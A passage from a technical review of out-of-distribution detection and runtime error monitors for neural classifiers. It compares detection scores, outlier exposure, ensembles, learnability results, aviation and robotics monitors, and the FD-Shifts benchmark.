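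The figures also depend on which networks were tested. Li and colleagues report 70% for the maximum logit of a ResNet-50 on iNaturalist, while Karmacharya and colleagues report 31%. The two teams probably used ResNet-50s with different training recipes, and Krumpl and colleagues found that the recipe can change a detector's result considerably. The 60% therefore applies to the 14 networks tested and doesn't establish a limit for logit-based scores in general.

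A test on language gave even higher error rates. Li and colleagues used BART, a language model that had been fine-tuned on Multi-NLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Its accuracy on ID data was 96.3%. On SNLI, a similar dataset built from image captions, FPR@95 was 95–96% for all four scores, no better than the 95% expected by chance. On QNLI, which comes from questions about Wikipedia articles, FPR@95 is 83–88% in the paper's detailed results but above 92% in its main text.

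SNLI uses the same three labels as Multi-NLI, so the shift from Multi-NLI to SNLI is covariate shift. The test did not measure whether BART's answers on the captions were wrong.

### Combined scores, outliers and an extra class

Combining features and logits should help if they fail on different images, but it cannot recover information that the features lack. Li and colleagues tested two combinations: virtual-logit matching (ViM), which converts the part of a feature vector outside the main directions of ID variation into an additional logit, and the sum of the normalised Mahalanobis score and MSP. These helped with many models on Textures but had no clear advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD.

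Combining scores can still protect against choosing the wrong family. In the comparison by Karmacharya and colleagues, the maximum logit had an average AUROC of 0.872 with a ResNet-50 and 0.753 with a vision transformer, while the Mahalanobis score had 0.740 and 0.894. ViM, which combines information from features and logits, had 0.893 with both.

Another approach is to show the classifier some OOD images during training. Outlier exposure, which Hendrycks and other colleagues introduced in 2018, adds a second term to the training loss:

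L = E_ID[CE(f(x), y)] + α · E_out[CE(f(x′), u)]

CE is the cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. E_ID and E_out are averages over the training images and the outliers. The target u gives every class the same probability, so with ten classes the second term is smallest when the network assigns 10% to each. The weight α sets how much this term counts. The method resembles the noise training of Hein and colleagues but uses real photographs instead of noise.

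Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with α = 0.5 and photographs of other objects as outliers. Detection improved on most of the new-class sets but not on MNIST digits, which look very different from the outliers. Accuracy fell on ordinary test images, and it fell by more than 10% under covariate shift. The shifted images came from two other collections of photographs that share CIFAR-10's classes and from a version of CIFAR-10 with 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur and snow. Li and colleagues attribute the drop in accuracy to training for uncertainty over such a wide range of images.

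This experiment used one small network and one set of outliers, so the size of the loss may not carry over to other models. But it shows that a higher detection AUROC can come with more wrong answers. A hospital whose new scanner produces noisier images would be worse off with such a classifier unless the detector also caught the extra errors.

A classifier could instead have an extra class for everything else. Li and colleagues consider this the most natural correction, because it trains the model on the question the user wants answered. They tested it with a ResNet-18 that had two known classes from CIFAR-100, keyboards and porcupines, and an "other" class of cups and skyscrapers. The model correctly put bottles and cans, which resemble cups, into the "other" class, but it did poorly on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines.

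Two classes are a very small sample of everything else, so a more varied "other" class would presumably work better. But the result depends on whether the training examples resemble the inputs the model later receives. Self-driving cars, for instance, encounter new kinds of object all the time. Narasimhan and colleagues and Franc and colleagues reduce this problem by using unlabelled samples.

### Ensembles and the uncertainty that more data removes

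Many researchers see the real fault in the kind of uncertainty that MSP measures. They distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from ambiguity in the data, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from not knowing which model is right. An ensemble of separately trained networks estimates both, as does a Bayesian model, which has a probability distribution over its parameters Θ. The total uncertainty about the label splits into two parts:

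H(E[p(y|x, Θ)]) = E[H(p(y|x, Θ))] + I(Y; Θ)

Here H is entropy, which measures how spread out a set of probabilities is, and E is the average over parameter settings or ensemble members. The left side is the entropy of the averaged prediction. The first term on the right is the average entropy of the individual predictions, the aleatoric part. The last term is the mutual information between the label and the parameters, the epistemic part, which measures how much the individual predictions disagree.

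Suppose an ensemble has two members that classify cats and dogs:

| Probability of "cat" (member A, member B) | Total, bits | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 90%, 10% | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 90%, 90% | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0 |

The first row could be a blurred picture of a familiar animal, and the second an unfamiliar object on which the members disagree. Their averaged predictions are identical, so MSP gives them the same score. Their epistemic parts differ, which makes the method attractive for OOD detection. However, if both members label a truck "cat" with 90% probability, as in the third row, the epistemic part is zero and the method fails to detect the truck.

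Li and colleagues object that epistemic uncertainty shrinks as ID data accumulate, while OOD inputs remain just as different from the training data. For example, suppose y = wx plus noise of variance 1, the training inputs have an average square of 1, and nothing is known about w beforehand. After n examples, the standard deviation of the estimated slope is 1/√n, so at x = 10 the standard deviation of the prediction is 10/√n. This falls from 1 after 100 examples to 0.01 after a million, so it no longer indicates that x = 10 is still far from the training data.

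They found the same effect with real features. They placed a Bayesian last layer, as in the method of Kristiadi and colleagues, on top of a trained ResNet-18 and trained it to classify airplanes, dogs and trucks. As the training set grew, detection worsened toward the level of an ordinary classifier.

Both examples use a model with few free parameters, which enough ID data can determine. A whole neural network is more flexible, so many different functions can agree where there is training data and disagree elsewhere. More pictures of cats and dogs therefore may not remove the disagreement about a truck. The experiment shows that Bayesian last layers lose their value as data accumulate, but not whether, or how quickly, the same happens to ensembles of whole networks.

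The opposing view is that good epistemic uncertainty rises outside the training data. In Valdenegro-Toro's lecture notes, a model that has learned one period of a sine wave becomes increasingly uncertain on either side, where its predictions are wrong. The notes also include exceptions. A network trained on MNIST digits and using an approximate Bayesian method gave very low uncertainty to some pictures of clothing and very high uncertainty to some digits.

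Work from 2026 suggests that the two sides are discussing different quantities. Paplhám and colleagues point out that, for a Bayesian model, mutual information is the expected regret under logarithmic loss, meaning how much worse the model's prediction is expected to be than the best possible one. If the relation in the example above really is a straight line, the prediction at x = 10 will be accurate, so the narrow uncertainty there is a good estimate of regret, even though it would be a poor OOD score.

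Their experiments support the distinction. On CIFAR-10H, the rankings of the fourteen methods by regret had a correlation of 0.93 between two sets of training runs. The rankings by near and far OOD detection had a correlation of 0.92 with each other. Noise alone therefore does not explain the weak correlation between detection and regret. The median of that correlation was 0.21 across five other image datasets with stable rankings. On CIFAR-10H it was higher, between 0.22 and 0.53, when they measured regret with other losses.

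Paplhám and colleagues measured regret on ID test images, so their results don't show how epistemic uncertainty behaves on unfamiliar images. But they do show that a high AUROC for OOD detection, which researchers often use as evidence of good epistemic uncertainty, is weak evidence of it.

### Larger models

Bigger networks with more varied training data learn more features, so fewer OOD images should be indistinguishable from in-distribution ones. Li and colleagues found that this happens, but slowly. The largest of their twelve models was ViT-G/14 DINOv2, a vision transformer trained on 142 million unlabeled images. Even with its features, the oracle's AUROC on ImageNet-OOD was below 0.95, and Li and colleagues call the remaining error of more than 5% irreducible. The best of six ordinary detectors did worse than the oracle with every model, but choosing the relevant directions for the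 Mahalanobis score closed much of the gap.

They also compared MSP across 54 models. Detection improved almost linearly with classification accuracy up to about 75% and varied more above that, much as Krumpl and colleagues found. Models pretrained on ImageNet-21K had distinctly higher AUROC on ImageNet-OOD than the others. ImageNet-21K contains the ImageNet-OOD classes, so these models had already learned to recognise the classes that were meant to be unfamiliar.

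### What the oracle leaves out

The oracle is linear, so calling its error irreducible is too strong. Suppose a single feature follows N(0, 1) for ID inputs, while half the OOD inputs are centred on −5 and half on 5. A linear rule can only rank inputs from one end of the scale to the other, so its AUROC is 0.5, whereas distance from zero separates the groups almost perfectly. With hundreds of features, a linear oracle is usually much stronger than this, and in the experiments it beat every detector. But its AUROC is only an estimate of the true limit, which could be higher.

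The oracle also uses only the final layer, where a classifier may have discarded details that earlier layers still contain. Karmacharya and colleagues tested this by comparing an input to the average of its predicted class at several layers. For the comparison, they used sparse autoencoders, networks that describe each layer's activity with a small number of active features. Adding earlier layers improved the AUROC on every dataset.

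The gains depended on the kind of shift. With a vision transformer, surface patterns and corrupted photographs were easiest to detect in earlier layers, but NINCO's new classes were easiest to detect in the last layer. The complete method had an AUROC of 0.953 on Textures, compared with 0.925 for the best of seven other methods. On NINCO, the corresponding scores were 0.873 and 0.872.

*Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) also finds that early layers are promising for detecting covariate shift, while the best layers for detecting new classes tend to be late in the network. *Mysteries of the Deep* (2025) reports that no single earlier layer reliably improves on the last, although combining layers helps with CLIP, a family of models trained on images and captions. Using earlier layers therefore weakens Li and colleagues' argument when the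 style or texture changes, but much less when new classes look like the old ones.

A large gap between the oracle and a detector is also harder to interpret than it seems. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) found such gaps in 19 tests on images, documents and text. A linear classifier with access to OOD examples reached AUROCs of 0.87 to 1.00, and no detector without that access closed the gap. In the hardest case, a newsgroup about Mac hardware, the linear classifier reached 0.88 and the detectors 0.51 to 0.60.

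But in another test, the linear classifier scored a perfect 1.00 on a class that was not new. Balachandran had found that a document benchmark labelled memos as OOD although the model had trained on them. The detector under study scored 0.326 because it correctly rated memos as familiar. After Balachandran retrained the model without memos, the detector scored 0.911.

An oracle can thus separate memos from other documents whether or not memos are familiar, so its AUROC shows that two known groups differ. A detector has the harder task of recognising that a group is new without knowing what the group is. Part of the gap may therefore be impossible to close with any method that learns only from ID data.

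### What ID data can teach

The same question has a mathematical version that does not depend on classifiers: can any algorithm learn to detect OOD inputs from ID data alone? Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, call detection learnable for a collection of ID–OOD pairs if some algorithm, given enough ID examples, gets close to the lowest possible risk for every pair in the collection. If a share α of inputs is OOD, the risk of a rule h is

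R_α(h) = (1 − α) · R_ID(h) + α · R_OOD(h),

where R_ID and R_OOD are its average losses on ID and OOD inputs. The training data contain no information about α, so the algorithm has to choose one rule for all values of α. The risk of any one rule is a straight line in α. Detection can therefore be learnable only if the lowest possible risk is a straight line too:

min R_α = (1 − α) · min R_ID + α · min R_OOD

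Overlap between the two sources can break this condition. Suppose ID inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, OOD inputs are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1.5, and each mistake counts as a loss of 1. Accepting everything gives an ID risk of zero, and rejecting everything gives an OOD risk of zero, so the right-hand side is zero for every α. But half of each group lies between 0.5 and 1, where no rule can tell them apart, so the lowest possible risk at α = 0.5 is 0.25.

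*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) extended the theory to AUROC, which does not depend on α. Learning is still difficult because different OOD sources require different rankings. In the earlier example, with ID inputs from N(0, 1) and OOD inputs from N(2, 1), the best score rises with x and has an AUROC of 0.921. If the OOD inputs come from N(−2, 1) instead, the same score has an AUROC of only 0.079. The ID data are identical in the two cases, so no algorithm can approach 0.921 in both.

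Fang and colleagues also proved that, even when the sources do not overlap, fully connected neural networks can learn detection only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but there are 256³⁰⁷² possible CIFAR-10 images, so the guarantee has little bearing on a training set of 50,000. Their positive results cover more restricted collections, including images that differ clearly from the training data in both class and style. They conclude that no detection algorithm will work everywhere.

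Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) reach a more optimistic conclusion in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*. The usual definition of learnability requires a single number of training examples that is enough for every ID distribution, but they let the number depend on the distribution. Even under this weaker requirement, detection is not guaranteed to be learnable when the ID and OOD distributions don't overlap. It is learnable if a gap of known width τ separates ID inputs from OOD inputs. The detector accepts an input exactly when it lies within τ of some training example. No OOD input can be that close, and with enough data almost every ID input will be.

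This is essentially nearest-neighbour detection, and the theorem helps explain why it often works and shows how it can fail. The classifier of airplanes, cats and trucks has no gap between cats and dogs in its features. The pixels do contain the difference, but distance in pixel space is a poor guide to what a picture shows. A detector therefore needs a representation in which unfamiliar inputs are far from familiar ones, and training on ID labels alone does not guarantee one.

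The learnability results thus support a narrower conclusion than the one Li and colleagues draw. Any method that learns only from ID data, whether or not it uses a classifier, needs some assumption about what OOD inputs are like. When that assumption is roughly right, as it often is when the OOD images show very different subjects from the ID images, classifier scores can work well even though they don't directly measure whether an input is OOD.

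Li and colleagues recommend deciding first whether a system should detect a shift or cope with it. Under mild covariate shift, such as noise or a change of hospital, they would often prefer a model that keeps answering correctly. Designers already build networks whose predictions change little under such shifts, so those predictions are a poor signal of a shift. For detection, they want new methods that estimate the probability that an input comes from another distribution. They therefore accept that a detector should identify inputs from another distribution, a goal rejected by researchers who judge a monitor by the errors it catches.

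## A simulated perfect detector that still lets errors through

Even a detector that perfectly separated inputs from different sources might not help catch a model's errors. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Joris Guérin and colleagues measured how much such a detector would help. They write for engineers who build runtime monitors, which check a network while it is in use and reject answers that look unsafe.

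They define a model's scope as the set of inputs it gets right:

D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}

The model's scope is the set of inputs x for which its answer f(x) matches the correct answer Ω(x). The ideal monitor accepts every input in this set and rejects all others. Guérin and colleagues call this task out-of-model-scope detection. It is failure detection with new-class inputs counted as errors. The scope depends on the network, so the ideal monitor changes whenever the network does.

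Guérin and colleagues regard OOD detection as a stand-in for error detection, based on the belief that a network has learned whatever its training set contains. They see no reason to keep the stand-in, because benchmarks come with labels and anyone can run the classifier and count its errors directly.

### Brightened photographs

They also argue that nobody can say exactly where OOD begins. When they brightened the CIFAR-10 test images, a ResNet-34's accuracy fell from 0.937 on the originals to 0.804, 0.552 and 0.379 at brightness factors of 2, 3 and 4.

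If images at factor 2 count as OOD, a good detector discards them even though the network still labels four in five correctly. If OOD starts at factor 4, the detector accepts images at factor 3, where the network is wrong almost half the time. Nothing in the photographs marks one step as the boundary, and at the highest level it is no longer obvious that a picture of a dog still shows a dog. Human judges can't determine the boundary either, because the images people find strange aren't necessarily the ones a network is likely to misclassify.

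One solution is to call a set of images OOD when the network's accuracy on it falls below a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 0.7, factor 2 is ID and factor 3 is OOD. This definition is unambiguous, but it depends on the network and applies only to whole sets, so a monitor can't use it to decide what to do with a single image.

### The simulation

For the main experiment, Guérin and colleagues set aside the question of how to define OOD and used the benchmarks' labels. Their simulated detector rejects every image labelled OOD and accepts every image in the ID test set, so its AUROC for separating ID from OOD is 1 by construction.

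The ID sets were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN. Each was paired with nine OOD sets: three with new classes, three with brightened, blurred or pixelated test images, and three with adversarial images. With two networks for each ID set, there were 54 scenarios. The metrics in each scenario were recall, the share of all errors that the detector rejects, and precision, the share of its rejections that are errors.

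With new classes, the detector's precision was 1 by definition. But its median recall over the 18 new-class scenarios was below 0.93, so in at least half of them it let through more than 7% of the errors, all of them on familiar images. With altered and adversarial images, it missed a larger share of the errors and also rejected many right answers.

CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so the accuracies above correspond to about 630 errors on the original photographs and 4,480 on the brightened copies at factor 3. A perfect detector rejects all the copies and none of the originals, so it catches 4,480 of the 5,110 errors, or 88%, but also discards 5,520 correct answers. At factor 2, it would catch 76% of the errors, and four in five of the answers it rejected would be correct.

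### The same detector with fewer unfamiliar inputs

Recall in this simulation depends on how the test was assembled. If e is the classifier's error rate on ID inputs and π is the share of inputs that belong to new classes, the recall of a perfect detector is

π / (π + (1 − π)·e).

Suppose a classifier makes 600 errors on 10,000 ID inputs, and someone adds either 10,000 new-class inputs or 100:

| | 10,000 new-class inputs | 100 new-class inputs |
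|---|---|---|
| All errors | 10,600 | 700 |
| Errors caught | 10,000 (94%) | 100 (14%) |
| Errors missed | 600 | 600 |
| Accuracy with no detector | 47.0% | 93.1% |
| Accuracy on accepted inputs | 94.0% | 94.0% |

The detector makes no mistakes in either column. Benchmarks often contain about as many OOD inputs as ID ones, or more. In many applications, however, new classes are rare, so most of a model's errors are misclassified ID inputs.

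The result also depends on the classifier's accuracy. The CIFAR-100 networks in these experiments classify only about 73% of test images correctly, according to *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (Dang, Delmas and colleagues, 2024), which uses networks from the same source. They therefore make about 2,700 errors on 10,000 test images, so even with 10,000 new-class images added, a perfect detector would catch only about 79% of all errors. The median of 0.93 is therefore not a general limit on what OOD detection can do for safety.

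The best argument for the perfect detector is in the last row of the table, where its user gets 94% accuracy however many new-class inputs arrive. The developers measured the same accuracy before they released the classifier, so if they judged it good enough, the detector preserves it. But Guérin and colleagues have surgical robots and self-driving cars in mind, where a single one of the remaining 600 errors could be catastrophic, and the detector catches none of them.

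### Six real monitors

Guérin and colleagues then ran six real monitors in the same 54 scenarios: MSP and the energy score (each with and without ReAct), the Mahalanobis score, and Outside-the-Box. Outside-the-Box draws the smallest boxes that contain the training images' feature vectors and rejects any input whose vector falls outside them. For each pair of monitors, the researchers tested statistically whether one was consistently better across the scenarios, first at catching OOD inputs and then at catching errors.

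The six monitors ranked differently at catching errors than at catching OOD inputs. Outside-the-Box clearly caught the largest share of errors but did not stand out in the same way on OOD inputs. The benefit of adding ReAct to MSP or energy was also easier to see on errors. An engineer who wanted the most cautious monitor and consulted only OOD results could have overlooked Outside-the-Box. This does not make it the best of the six, because a monitor can catch more errors just by rejecting more inputs. The difference between the two tests is also smaller than the one Krumpl and colleagues later found for GRAM, which was excellent at one task and no better than chance at the other.

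A monitor meant to catch errors may work slightly better if engineers fit it only to training images that the network classifies correctly. The CIFAR-10 network misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images, and such images tend to be outliers that stretch the boxes. When Guérin and colleagues excluded misclassified images from the fitting of Outside-the-Box, its average recall of errors rose from 0.75 to 0.77, while precision stayed at about 0.68.

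The other five monitors needed thresholds, and Guérin and colleagues chose those that gave the highest F1, a combination of precision and recall. This requires knowing which answers are wrong. Dang and colleagues, who include Guérin, tested what happens without this knowledge. They set thresholds for four monitors in 216 cases, each time using one of four image sets: ID images alone, or ID images plus examples of the coming shift, the eight other shifts, or both.

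Thresholds worked best when the tuning images included the shift the monitor would face and no others. Using the eight other shifts instead, alongside the ID images, helped under one criterion for choosing the threshold and hurt under another, apparently because such varied images spread the scores too widely. Dang and colleagues recommend using ID images alone when nobody knows what shift to expect. So even when monitors are tested on errors, whoever chooses the threshold still has to guess what OOD inputs will look like.

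### Monitors for landing aircraft

In aviation, researchers have begun to combine monitors of different kinds. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), again including Guérin, did so in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, for a network that finds the runway in pictures taken during landing. They used three monitors:

- An operating-domain monitor checks the aircraft's position and orientation against the range for a normal approach.
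- An OOD monitor measures each image's brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges, and rejects values that are extreme compared with the training images.
- An out-of-model-scope monitor draws boxes around the values in the network's last layer, fitted only to correct detections.

They reserve the name "OOD monitor" for methods that use only the input. They call any method that uses the network's features or outputs an out-of-model-scope monitor, including MSP, energy and the Mahalanobis score, which are usually called OOD detectors. They draw this line because an unusual feature vector can come either from an unfamiliar image or from the network's error on a familiar one.

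The test used 2,212 computer-generated images of 79 runways that the network had not seen. The network was wrong on 20.2% of them, by a strict standard for how precisely it had to locate the runway. The first three columns of figures are shares of all images. The last follows from them:

| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors missed | Right answers rejected | Errors among rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
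| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | – |
| Operating domain | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 22% |
| OOD | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 21% |
| Out of model scope | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 38% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 24% |

Dario and colleagues emphasise that the monitors complement each other, since together they catch about twice as many errors as any one alone. The last column is less encouraging, because 21% of the images the OOD monitor rejected were errors, compared with about 20% for images rejected at random. All three monitors together rejected 40.8% of the images and caught errors on 9.7% of all images. Rejecting the same number at random would have caught errors on 8.2%.

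The results were different when Dario and colleagues corrupted the images. Under the heaviest noise, the network was wrong on 81.6% of images. The OOD monitor caught all of these errors, but only by rejecting every image, while the out-of-model-scope monitor caught about 6% of them. They explain that noise disturbs a monitor that depends on the network's internal values just as it disturbs the network. Even under the mildest noise, when the network was still right on 68% of images, the OOD monitor rejected all but 0.2%. Dario and colleagues consider this acceptable because such corruption is rare in practice, but they also conclude that the monitors in general reject too many right answers for use in safety-critical systems.

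The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls for monitoring a model's output and its internal representation of the situation during operation, as well as its input, according to Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026) in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*. EASA has also proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the EU's AI Act. However, the boundary of an AI component's operating domain is still difficult to draw. Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, finds that EASA's framework gives developers only limited guidance on deriving that domain from assumptions about the whole system.

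Valentin and colleagues address the third item, the internal representation. They use the term "out of model scope" differently, for an input whose internal representation lacks the features needed for a good answer. Their network locates the four corners of a runway. They broke its internal vectors down into 512 recurring patterns and found that 34 of these were enough to distinguish pictures containing the runway from pictures with all four corners out of view, with an AUROC of 0.96.

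When no corner is in view, every answer is wrong, so the test resembles detection of a new class. It does not cover poor answers on pictures that do show the runway. The network's average error on test images was 4.4 pixels while the median was only 1.9, so it did give some such answers.

### Robots that often succeed in unfamiliar conditions

*VLA-Scope* (Zhu, Liu and Liu, 2026) separates the two questions by testing them one after the other. It evaluates OpenVLA, a model that turns camera images and written instructions into a robot arm's movements, on ten simulated tasks. The tasks were run under seven kinds of shift, such as a moved camera, a reworded instruction, different lighting or a new arrangement of objects, with 200 attempts for each kind.

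The robot succeeded in 751 of these 1,400 attempts. The failure rate ranged from 27.5% when the objects were rearranged to 77.5% when the camera moved. A perfect OOD detector would flag all 1,400 attempts, even though more than half succeeded.

The first stage of VLA-Scope classifies the initial image and instruction as ID or OOD and identifies the kind of shift. It was trained on labelled examples of all seven kinds, an advantage most detectors lack, and it separated ID from OOD inputs with an AUROC of 0.945. The second stage runs only if the first flags the input. It uses the kind of shift, the robot's movements so far and the model's internal vectors to estimate the risk of failure.

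Zhu and colleagues tested the second stage on its own by running it on all 1,400 attempts. Its AUROC for distinguishing failures from successes was 0.69 after 10 movements and 0.85 after 60. Using only the predicted kind of shift gave 0.67, so most of the useful information came from watching the robot act.

The first stage failed to flag 216 of the shifted attempts. The robot failed in 45 of these (21%), compared with 51% of the flagged attempts, so the OOD decision is informative about failure. But because the second stage runs only on flagged attempts, the system would have given no estimate of the risk for those 45 failures. It would also give none for failures under ordinary conditions, which the study did not count.

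### Flagging only the shifts that matter

Another approach is to build the model's task into the detector. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* describes a robot that learned to avoid collisions in buildings with white ceilings. It should work just as well under black ceilings, but neural networks are often highly uncertain when inputs change in ways like this. A task-aware detector would ignore the change in ceiling color.

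Kozyra and Reinert (2026) propose such a detector in *TASTE*. It combines a model of the training density p with the gradient of the classifier's output f, which measures how f responds to a small change in each pixel. For a classifier, f is usually the probability of the predicted class. For each input, they compute

L(x) = Δf(x) + ∇log p(x) · ∇f(x),

where Δf is the sum of the second derivatives of f. Under mild conditions, L(x) averages zero over the training distribution. If the inputs come from another distribution q, the average becomes

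−E_q[∇f(x) · ∇log(q(x)/p(x))].

The second gradient describes how the distribution has shifted. If the distribution shifts only in directions that leave f unchanged, the product is zero, however large the shift.

Kozyra and Reinert tested this by training a small network to learn the function x₂ − x₁ on two-dimensional points from a standard Gaussian distribution. They then shifted the distribution 10 units in various directions. For the exact function and a shift of (μ₁, μ₂), the average TASTE signal is μ₁ − μ₂. This is 0 if both coordinates increase equally and 14.1 if the first increases while the second decreases by the same amount. The two shifts are equally unusual by a density score. The network's prediction error peaked in the directions where the TASTE signal was strongest.

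But a model that had learned x₂ − x₁ exactly would make no errors in any direction, and its signal would still be 14.1. TASTE detects shifts that affect the model's output. Such shifts often cause errors, as they did for the small network, but not always.

An experiment with MNIST digits gave a similar result. Moving a digit within a larger frame changed neither the classifier's accuracy nor the average TASTE score, while rotating it lowered the accuracy and raised the score. Likelihood scores did not separate the harmless change from the harmful one. But these results are averages over many images, and Kozyra and Reinert caution that their guarantees for whole distributions do not ensure reliable decisions about single inputs.

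The larger benchmarks for TASTE do not test its central idea. On CIFAR-10, TASTE had the highest average AUROC of ten detectors, at 0.630, though on the standard OOD datasets it scored 0.765 against 0.852 for energy. Both comparisons scored detectors on separating ID from OOD images, so a corrupted image counted as one to flag even if the classifier still labelled it correctly. A detector that ignored harmless corruption, as TASTE aims to do, would score lower. Measuring the errors that remain as coverage falls would be a fairer test.

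### The safety engineers' reply

Victoria Hodge and two colleagues at the University of York, who wrote the review with the ceiling example, accept much of this criticism. They object to studies that use "in-distribution" to mean "safe". They still want OOD detection, but alongside monitors for the sensors, the flow of data, and the model's response time and outputs.

Hodge and colleagues' main reason for warnings is that a system may be operating outside the conditions its safety case covers, whatever its error rate there. Developers prepare a safety case before a safety-critical system goes into use. It is a documented argument that the system is acceptably safe under stated conditions. Outside those conditions the system may still give right answers, but nobody has shown that they can be relied on. Guérin and colleagues would count rejecting such a right answer as a false alarm, while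 Hodge and colleagues would consider the warning justified. Hodge and colleagues also want monitors to detect slow changes, such as crops growing around a farm robot, which may mean that the model needs retraining and the safety case needs revision. A monitor that only judges answers one at a time could miss such a trend.

This argument works best for written, measurable limits, such as an aircraft's approach angle. Training data are an unreliable guide to those limits. Dario and colleagues found that only 64% of the training images in the runway dataset met its stated operating conditions. A detector fitted to all the images would have learned to accept approaches that the safety case did not cover.

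## FD-Shifts: ranking detection scores by the errors they catch

Guérin and colleagues compared six monitors by the errors they caught. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) makes a larger comparison of this kind, using scores from several research fields. In its benchmark, FD-Shifts, no method consistently beat a plain softmax baseline, and OOD detectors did best only on some of the tests with new classes.

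### Four fields with one stated goal

Researchers in four fields give the same reason for their work. They want to catch silent failures, the wrong answers that a classifier gives without any warning. But each field has its own tests:

| Field | Usual measure | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Misclassification detection | AUROC for right vs wrong answers | the classifier's accuracy, and most shifts |
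| OOD detection | AUROC for ID vs OOD inputs | whether the answers are right, and covariate shift |
| Selective classification | error rate at a chosen coverage | most shifts |
| Uncertainty quantification | measures that mix ranking with calibration | scores that are not probabilities |

AUROC ignores the classifier's accuracy, which matters because some methods change the classifier. On CIFAR-100, Jaeger and colleagues compared MSP averaged over 50 runs with randomly disabled units (Monte Carlo dropout) with ConfidNet, which trains an additional network to estimate the probability of the correct class. ConfidNet was better at telling right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.889 against 0.875, but the dropout classifier was more accurate, at 75.5% against 73.3%. Users need to know which system lets fewer errors through, and they can't judge that from AUROC or accuracy alone.

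FD-Shifts tests how well each score detects the classifier's errors on ordinary test images, corrupted images, unseen sub-classes and new classes. To test unseen sub-classes, Jaeger and colleagues used the broad categories of CIFAR-100, such as "fish", each of which contains five classes. They trained a classifier to recognise the categories from four of the classes and tested it on the fifth. This is covariate shift because the correct label for an unfamiliar kind of fish is still "fish". Other datasets contained wildlife photographs from automatic cameras, tissue samples from several hospitals, and 13 broad categories from ImageNet.

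### The area under the risk–coverage curve

To combine accuracy and ranking in one number, Jaeger and colleagues recommend the area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC). One sorts the answers from most to least confident and accepts them one at a time. At each step, the selective risk is the error rate among the answers accepted so far. In the simple form used by *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026), AURC is the average of these risks:

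AURC = (1/N) · Σ_i (errors among the top i answers) / i

Here is the calculation for five answers:

| Rank | Answer | Coverage | Errors accepted | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | right | 40% | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | wrong | 60% | 1 | 1/3 |
| 4 | right | 80% | 1 | 1/4 |
| 5 | wrong | 100% | 2 | 2/5 |

The average is 0.197. It would be 0.13 if both errors came last and 0.71 if they came first. The FD-Shifts code joins the points with straight lines, which gives 0.157 here, but the difference is negligible with thousands of images.

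Accuracy limits what a score can achieve. On a large test set with accuracy a, a random order gives an AURC of about 1 − a, and a perfect order gives

1 − a + a · ln a.

An AURC is therefore hard to interpret without these two limits, and comparing AURCs from tests with different accuracies can mislead.

### MSP against the Mahalanobis score

These are AURCs multiplied by 1,000 for vision transformers trained on CIFAR-100, and lower is better. The limits follow from the accuracies, where every answer on a new class counts as wrong.

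| Test images | Accuracy | Perfect order | MSP | Mahalanobis | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.6% | 4 | 14.2 | 21.4 | 84 |
| Unseen sub-classes | 79.9% | 22 | 70.0 | 158 | 201 |
| New classes from CIFAR-10 | 45.2% | 189 | 238 | 219 | 548 |
| New classes from TinyImageNet | 45.2% | 189 | 255 | 222 | 548 |
| House numbers | 24.1% | 416 | 456 | 470 | 759 |

The Mahalanobis score did better than MSP on two of the three sets of new classes. On unseen sub-classes, its AUROC for separating right from wrong answers was 0.576, not much better than chance, compared with 0.818 for MSP. The classifier labelled four in five of these images correctly, so being unfamiliar was a poor sign that an image had been mislabelled. MSP also did better on corrupted images (69.0 against 83.4).

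The Mahalanobis score did worse on the wildlife photographs. Its AURC on ordinary test images was 188, against 86.1 for MSP, and it was worse than MSP even on species the classifier had never seen (360 against 267). For the house numbers, the maximum logit had the best AURC, at 452. Jaeger and colleagues concluded that OOD methods help only with a narrow range of shifts.

Methods designed to catch errors did not do much better. ConfidNet and two others that change how the network trains struggled to beat simple baselines, even on the datasets their inventors had proposed them for. On the tissue samples, however, ConfidNet beat MSP when the classifier was a convolutional network.

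### A rounding fault that could reverse the result

MSP did this well only after Jaeger and colleagues corrected a numerical fault. Computers usually store probabilities as 32-bit numbers, which cannot represent a value such as 0.99999999. When the other classes have a combined probability below about 3 in 100 million, the top probability rounds to exactly 1. MSP cannot rank the answers affected by this rounding, because they all get the same score.

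On CIFAR-10, this happened to 82% of the vision transformer's answers. The AUROC of MSP for separating right from wrong answers was 0.8585 with 32-bit numbers and 0.9490 with 64-bit numbers. The Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.904, so the number format determined which score looked better. With 16-bit numbers, which people use to save disk space, the AUROC of MSP fell to 0.693.

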